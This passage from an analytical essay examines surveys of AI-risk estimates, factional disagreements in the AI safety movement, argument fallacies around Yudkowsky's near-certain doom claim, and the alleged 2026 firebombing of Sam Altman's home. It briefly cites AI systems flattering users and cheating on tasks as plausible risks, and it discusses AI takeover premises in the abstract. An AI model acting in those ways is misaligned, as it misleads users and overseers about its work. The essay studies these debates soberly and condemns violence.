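The best recent evidence comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers published.

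| Measure | Answer |
|---|---|
| Median | 25% |
| Mean | 34% |
| Middle half of the answers | 14% to 50% |
| Full range | 5% to 95% |
| Most common band | 20% to 29% |
| People who answered 70% or more | 9 of 59 (15%) |

The question was about the overall chance of disaster, while Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence. A respondent could therefore give a moderate answer and still agree with them, but the poll's results limit how many did. Every respondent gave at least a 50% chance that AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, would arrive by 2045. If someone thinks AGI is at least 50% likely and puts the overall risk at 25%, the risk they assign to disaster given AGI can be at most 50% (25% ÷ 50%). At least half of the respondents put the overall risk at 25% or less, so at least half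 were far from certain that AGI would end in disaster. They could still be nearly certain that superintelligence would, but only if they thought nobody was likely to build it this century.

Suppose the 59 were a random sample from a much larger group. A standard 95% interval for the share of that group who would answer 70% or more is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is 9/59, n is 59 and z is 1.96. That gives about 8% to 27%.

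The formula allows only for random sampling error, but these people weren't sampled at random. The organisers chose whom to invite, the guests chose whether to come, and the respondents chose whether to let anyone see their answers. If people who answer 70% or more were half as likely as everyone else to be invited, come and share their answers, we should double the observed odds of 9 to 50, which raises the estimate from 15% to 26%. If they were twice as likely, we should halve the odds, which lowers it to 8%. So a fairly modest bias could move the estimate to either end of the interval, even without sampling error. Allowing for both gives a range of about 4% to 42%. Even at the top of that range, people who answer 70% or more are a minority, and 70% is still well short of near-certainty.

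The bias is probably real. One commenter on the results wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the views of one cluster around effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. The commenter guessed that this cluster does about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. They also complained of an echo chamber, in which organisers tell like-minded guests to read memos by prominent members of the cluster, poll those guests, and report that the field's leaders agree. Another commenter listed five other circles, including those around MIRI, Pause AI and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that about half of the five had decent representation, which implies that the others were poorly represented.

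The organisers accepted that the guests shared a broad outlook, which they thought fair for an event about existential risk. But they doubted that the memos had much influence, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos appeared first, and many people had probably answered the poll before reading any. This is a reasonable defence of the answers about priorities, which the memos discussed, but a weaker defence of the 25% figure, which depends mainly on who attended.

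The missing people could move that figure either way. More guests from MIRI would surely raise it, and guests from Pause AI might too, but academics would probably lower it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Nobody at the Summit answered below 5%, whereas some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at less than one in a million.

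### An earlier survey, and a wrong guess

Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed a similar group in May 2021. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. The other question asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. One person answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

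We can't tell from these figures whether the field has become more or less worried since. Bensinger set no deadline, and a future can be drastically worse than it might have been without anyone dying or losing power. His results are more useful for showing how much an average depends on who replies.

Five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. Their mean answer to the question about AI systems' behaviour was 80%, compared with 28% for the others, which makes the combined mean about 37%. If one in 43 had worked at MIRI, as in another survey of the field from around the same time, the same group averages would have given a combined mean of 29%.

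The other survey had 75 respondents and a median of only 10%, even though it also counted disasters from the misuse of AI. The answer choices may be part of the reason. Fourteen were below 10% and two were above 90%, which Bensinger suspected made low answers look normal. His own survey may have had the opposite problem, since respondents could have known that he was a pessimist.

Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disaster from unsolved safety problems above 10%. On the closest question in his survey, only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) did. He reported that he had been wrong and said he should have hedged more. The sample is small, but if someone at the centre of the field can overestimate his colleagues' pessimism, outsiders who know the field mainly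 through Yudkowsky's book probably can too.

### Company staff and protesters

Nobody seems to have published a poll of AI companies' safety staff, or of any protest group, in 2025 or 2026. The nearest thing for company staff is a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies had signed by the end of July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Someone could sign that whether they put the risk at 1% or 95%, and the number of signatures doesn't show what everybody else in those companies thinks.

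Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Like Hubinger, he gave only a minimum. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down", but he didn't say how many (The Washington Times, 2026).

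Protest organisations don't require their supporters to be certain of doom. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced development, publishes a list of well-known people's p(doom) figures and invites readers to join "however high your p(doom) is". An older version of the list implies that PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, put his own at 40%. That is higher than most answers at the Summit, but it still means he thought things would probably turn out all right.

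Near-certainty of doom is a minority view among the people who have been polled. The common view is that the risk is substantial, and three-quarters of the Summit's respondents put it at roughly 14% or higher. It is unknown how common near-certainty is among protesters and company staff.

### What the clusters want

Two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% may want very different things. For example, one might take a job at Anthropic while the other protests outside its office.

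| Cluster | What it mostly wants |
|---|---|
| MIRI and its allies | A ban on building superintelligence |
| The effective altruism network | Safety research and regulation, and for some of its members a cautious company among the leaders |
| Safety staff at AI companies | Safer models, and a way for the whole industry to slow down |
| PauseAI and similar groups | A pause, leading to binding international rules |

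The split between the top two rows is an old one. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces it to the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which at first doubted that AI safety deserved money. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. The funder made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since spent more than $530 million on it. (Justen works for an organisation that it funds.)

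The two sides now argue about Anthropic in particular. People close to Yudkowsky tend to regard it as hypocritical for building what it warns about. People close to Coefficient Giving are more likely to think that only a company with the most advanced models can do the necessary research, push its rivals into better commitments, and warn governments in time. This second group also has ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky joined in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's main donor was an early investor.

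Max Tegmark, a leading supporter of the call to prohibit superintelligence, divides the AI safety community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025). One wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it expects somebody to build it anyway, and the other doesn't want to race at all. He says the first tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding standards like those for new medicines. He offered the heads of all the leading US AI companies the chance to sign the call, and none did.

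Many readers rejected the choice. One wanted governments to try hard for global coordination, but also wanted safety research that would help if they failed. This reader thought a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. Another agreed that nobody should race but thought stopping would be extremely hard. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, calls the division counterproductive.

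Events have also blurred this distinction. Dario Amodei didn't sign the call for a prohibition, but he did sign "Pacing the Frontier" and has asked the industry to slow down. The protesters who marched through San Francisco in July 2026 asked for only a conditional commitment. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) quotes their demand that the head of each major lab commit to pausing "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same", which a researcher who thinks no company should stop alone could agree to.

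Campaigners also disagree about whether to involve the public. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that a popular movement would eventually drop existential risk in favour of causes that attract more people, such as opposition to data centres. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that politicians will ignore the concerns of anyone who doesn't organise. Leicht has some reason to worry, because in a 2025 poll extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. But campaigners who talk only about extinction may struggle to build a movement for the same reason.

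PauseAI has tried to solve this by forming alliances, which makes membership even harder to define. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, equal numbers came from PauseAI and from Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on the harm AI is already doing. An average of the marchers' p(doom) would therefore have mixed the answers of people who came to prevent extinction with those of people who came to protest present harms.

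## When the most extreme voices may stand for the rest

It is fair to call Yudkowsky overconfident, at least about his 99% estimate, but that isn't enough to discredit concern about AI risk, because thousands of other people share the concern and most of them give lower estimates. Few critics say outright that his overconfidence discredits it, but many articles about the movement leave that impression.

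### A vivid member and a weak argument

In 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published an experiment in which people read a short description of a man and estimated the chance that he was an engineer. Some had heard that the descriptions came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others had heard the reverse. That difference should have changed the odds more than fivefold, but both groups gave nearly the same answers. They judged how much the man resembled an engineer and ignored how common engineers were, a habit that Kahneman and Tversky called representativeness.

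People make a similar error about a movement when they judge the whole by a member who seems typical. Yudkowsky seems like a typical AI doomer because the popular picture of one is largely based on him, but that doesn't show how many people agree with him. At the Summit on Existential Security, only about 15% of respondents put the chance of disaster at 70% or more.

News coverage makes it hard to avoid mistaking the most extreme voices for the whole field. Suppose 15 of every 100 people in the field hold extreme views, and journalists quote each of them ten times as often as each of the others. A reader would then see 150 quotations from people with extreme views for every 85 from everyone else, and might reasonably conclude that nearly two-thirds of the field thinks like Yudkowsky.

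The weak man is a related mistake about arguments. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) describes a critic who defeats the weakest argument an opponent actually makes, then draws a larger conclusion about the opponent or the whole case. In the paper's example, supporters of local food say that it saves fuel, needs less fertiliser and helps nearby farms. A critic shows that the fuel savings are tiny and calls the entire idea crazy. Unlike a straw man, a weak man involves no misquotation, so a critic can quote Yudkowsky accurately and still commit the fallacy.

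Aikin and Casey accept that weak arguments need answering, especially when many people believe them. The fallacy is using the answer to end the discussion, or to suggest that the other side isn't worth hearing. A claim that extinction is at least 95% likely is harder to defend than a claim that it is at least 10% likely, because anything that proved the higher figure would also prove the lower one. Refuting the higher figure is therefore easier, but the lower one still needs an answer.

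### What the critic is trying to prove

To show that people in the movement are overconfident, a critic needs their estimates, not just Yudkowsky's, and a reason to think those estimates are too high.

To show that the movement's argument fails, a critic has to find a premise that others in the movement also rely on and give good reasons to doubt it. Temperament doesn't matter here, because an overconfident person may still have a sound argument for a weaker claim than the one they make.

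The charge that the movement does harm requires evidence about consequences, such as bad laws, frightened teenagers or violence. A few extreme members could matter a great deal to this charge even if everyone else in the movement disagrees with them. This charge is also independent of the other two charges, because a movement could be right about AI and still do harm.

### The case for judging by the extremes

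Barnett and colleagues found "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", but they argue that Yudkowsky is its central figure and that his book with Soares is the nearest thing to a canonical case for doom. This is a reasonable way to choose a target. Critics who answer a little-known moderate will hear that they have missed the real argument. They also can't refute the real argument if nobody will say which version it is.

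Yudkowsky was also writing about misaligned superintelligence long before most of today's moderates took up the subject. Duncan (2026) argues in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that readers can't weigh the warnings of September 2026 without understanding the 25-year-old internet subculture that the loudest of them come from. People from that subculture work in AI labs, safety institutes and the charities that decide what "AI safety" means. Duncan describes a ceremony of songs and readings in Berkeley in December 2025, where the organiser said "I don't think we're gonna make it" to nearly 500 people, some of them employees of such organisations.

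Yudkowsky has some political influence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he recalls that people proposing a national ban on new data centres asked him about it. He replied that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. Anyone affected by such a law has good reason to care more about Yudkowsky's views than about the median answer in a poll.

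His influence is therefore relevant to the charge of harm, while Duncan's history is more relevant to whether the movement's members reached their views independently. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports a similar complaint about money. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a researcher named Parker Thayer found that "AI doomers" had spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes and belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies.

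This is a reason to be less impressed by the size of the reaction, but not to think Coxon was wrong. A ceremony in Berkeley also can't explain the median answer of 5% in Grace's 2023 survey, since few of the 2,778 AI researchers who took part can belong to that scene.

The fact that the movement has a central figure is a poor reason to think its whole case depends on him. If the movement has no standard text, it has several arguments, and a critic who wants to refute them all has to answer the strongest. Barnett and colleagues, for example, argue that AI systems behave in human ways rather than alien ones. A defender can give up the word "alien", because an AI with ordinary selfish human motives and far more power than anyone else would also be dangerous.

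But critics shouldn't have to keep repairing an argument before they refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares meant their book to cover the entire core argument, and they do think AI's aims would be alien, so a version without that claim is no longer their argument. It is fair to refute the book's argument as written, as long as the critic doesn't claim to have refuted the repaired version too.

Barnett and colleagues are mostly careful about this. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science, but add that it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares simply by calling them religious leaders. They also accept that risks with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating on tasks, are plausible.

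### Does refuting the extreme claim damage the moderate one?

One way to check is to imagine that a refutation succeeds and see how a moderate's estimate changes. Carlsmith's 5% is convenient for this because it is the product of the probabilities of six premises. In the table, a successful refutation of one premise lowers that premise's probability to 10% rather than zero, since few arguments about future AI could justify complete confidence.

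| What the critic refutes | Change to Carlsmith's premises | His estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence | None | 5% |
| An AI takeover would kill everybody | None, because he counts any permanent loss of power | 5% |
| Alignment is hard | 40% falls to 10% | 1.3% |
| Failures would grow until humanity lost control | 40% falls to 10% | 1.3% |
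| Alignment is hard, *and* failures would grow until humanity lost control | Both fall to 10% | 0.3% |

A critic who proves only that 99% is too high has not refuted Carlsmith, who never believed it, or the people at the Summit who answered 25%. But if someone's entire 25% depended on alignment being hard, and a critic also persuaded them to cut the probability they gave that premise by three-quarters, their estimate would fall to about 6%.

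In their essay, Barnett and colleagues make an argument of this more damaging kind. They ask readers to imagine that people use genetic engineering to make each generation smarter. After enough generations, the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else, but people would have had many chances along the way to notice and correct problems. If AI develops like this, engineers will get better at alignment through practice, and governments will have time to respond to failures. Both of the premises that Carlsmith put at 40% would then be less likely.

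This matters much more than how confident Yudkowsky is. But the comparison is weak because a human generation takes over 20 years, while AI companies release new models every few months, so people would have far less time to notice and correct problems.

Refuting near-certainty can lower a moderate estimate, because some people reach theirs by averaging other people's estimates, weighted by how much they trust each one. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right and doom is 99% likely, and an 80% chance that the sceptics are right and it is 1% likely. Her estimate is about 21%. If a critic convinces her that Yudkowsky's argument supports only 50%, her estimate falls to about 11%. It therefore helps to ask moderates whether they worked out their own numbers or averaged other people's.

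### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. It set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that a 20-year-old from Texas travelled there to kill Altman. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found him with kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors.

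He had also written about "our impending extinction", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). He faces federal and state charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that, after a July hearing, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. No court had yet tested the evidence.

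AI safety groups quickly condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that such violence would be immoral even if it were effective.

Yudkowsky put more weight on the claim that violence isn't effective. If one executive left, he argued, the company would find another, and if one company closed, others would buy its chips. He said only an international ban could work, so killing someone to stop superintelligence makes as little sense as killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. Commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* pointed out that the comparison probably misses how an attacker thinks, since the head of an AI company is involved with AI in a way that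 puppies aren't involved with cancer. One also said that some people are uncomfortable reading a long argument that terrorism wouldn't work instead of a plain statement that it is wrong.

The forum post *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* was online before the attack, so rejecting violence wasn't a new position that people adopted for publicity. The discussion there addresses the worry that someone who expects doom has nothing to lose. According to that discussion, even for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 98%, an act that raised it to 99% would be a catastrophe because it would halve the remaining chance of survival.

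The accused man's links to the movement are disputed. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI says he had no role in the organisation. Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* says he held six "community roles" there. Both may be true, because a "role" on Discord is a label attached to a user's account, and having six needn't mean he did anything for PauseAI.

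PauseAI also calls him a "lone individual", which may have been premature. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

### Who is to blame, and for what?

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at what they had helped to incite. People replied that AI executives often warn of disaster too, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Altman is one of these executives, so if warning that AI could cause mass destruction amounts to incitement, his own warnings have incited people against him.

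In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026) quotes a more careful version of the charge from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed these groups. Weiss-Blatt argues that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even without a call for violence, which she doesn't accuse the groups of making. She also points to an earlier warning sign from November 2025, when OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted a colleague during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence.

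The attack can't show that the fear of extinction is unfounded, because what a superintelligence would do doesn't depend on how a frightened man reacts to reading about it. Yudkowsky makes this point sarcastically by imagining laws of physics that stop any proposition from being true if somebody could use it to argue for violence. The attack is also almost useless as evidence about whether other members are overconfident.

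It does have some bearing on harm. Weiss-Blatt's claim is causal, so supporting it would require evidence of a higher rate of violence among people who hear apocalyptic warnings than among similar people who don't. Two cases in five months are worrying, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many people heard the same warnings and harmed no one. If the defence is right about psychosis, the warnings may have influenced the choice of target without causing the violence.

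People also turn violent over AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. The councillor found a note under the doormat reading "No data centers". A Princeton group that tracks political violence counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Most objections to data centres concern things like electricity bills and noise, so some of this anger would remain even if everyone stopped talking about doom.

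PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely by giving frightened people something else to do. That is plausible, but PauseAI has an interest in believing it, and nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. Stop AI can at least point to a rule it enforced. In a public post reported by Fortune, it said the accused man had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

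Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Sharon Goldman that it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He thinks ignoring their concerns can make matters worse, citing the Luddites, who turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, takes what seems the most sensible position. He doesn't think it's appropriate to blame the AI safety community, but he says people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be a continuing effort.

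That effort matters most for those who say that doom is close and nearly certain, because they give a frightened reader the least hope. Garry's List reports that the accused man called extinction "nearly certain" in January 2026 and had recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book about a month earlier. This is a reason for near-certain pessimists to choose their words carefully, but a much weaker reason to hold Carlsmith or Hinton responsible.

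### The opposite error

Defenders of the movement can make these mistakes in reverse. In its statement on the attack, PauseAI says that concern about advanced AI "is not a fringe position", and attributes it to leading researchers, members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, and the Bank of England. That is true, but a central bank can worry about what AI might do to financial markets without expecting anyone to die. Near-certainty of extinction remains a minority view, no matter how many institutions worry about milder harms.

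Aikin and Casey call this kind of defence an iron man, in which someone replaces a weak claim with a stronger one and credits it to the original speaker. In their example, the American politician Eric Cantor falsely denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that taxes fell overall under Reagan. That claim was easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it, and substituting it made the interviewer who had challenged him look mistaken about something she had never disputed.

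If a critic says that a 99% chance of AI doom is unjustified, it doesn't answer them to reply that a hundred experts, backed by 30 countries, take AI risk seriously, because the critic may take it seriously too. Their *International AI Safety Report* doesn't help the pessimist's case, because it calls the likelihood of losing control uncertain, and someone who accepts that can't also be 99% sure.

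Improving an opponent's argument is often kind, and teachers regularly do it for students. In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, Aikin and Casey (2016) use the difference between good and bad cases to mark the limits of open-mindedness. Yudkowsky stays within those limits when he cites a public statement in which hundreds of scientists and other prominent people compare the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war, because he doesn't present them as supporters of his own much stronger view. He says that most of them are latecomers who haven't grasped all the reasons to worry, and claims only that what they signed is enough to justify a law.

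Yudkowsky is less fair to his critics. He writes that "Opponents of AI regulation want any danger of extinction to imply unacceptable consequences", as if they all argued like the worst of them. Some do argue badly. Elon Musk, for example, dismissed the reaction to Coxon's resignation as a "psy op", which doesn't show that Coxon was wrong. But Kraus and Collier don't argue that way, and their objections don't depend on anything Musk wrote.

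Yudkowsky also complains that critics invent quotations, such as one proposing "nuking datacenters". In 2023 he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* reminded him that he had once imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons, and another quoted his later retraction and apology. The quotation may still be invented, but some people who repeat it are probably misremembering something he did say.
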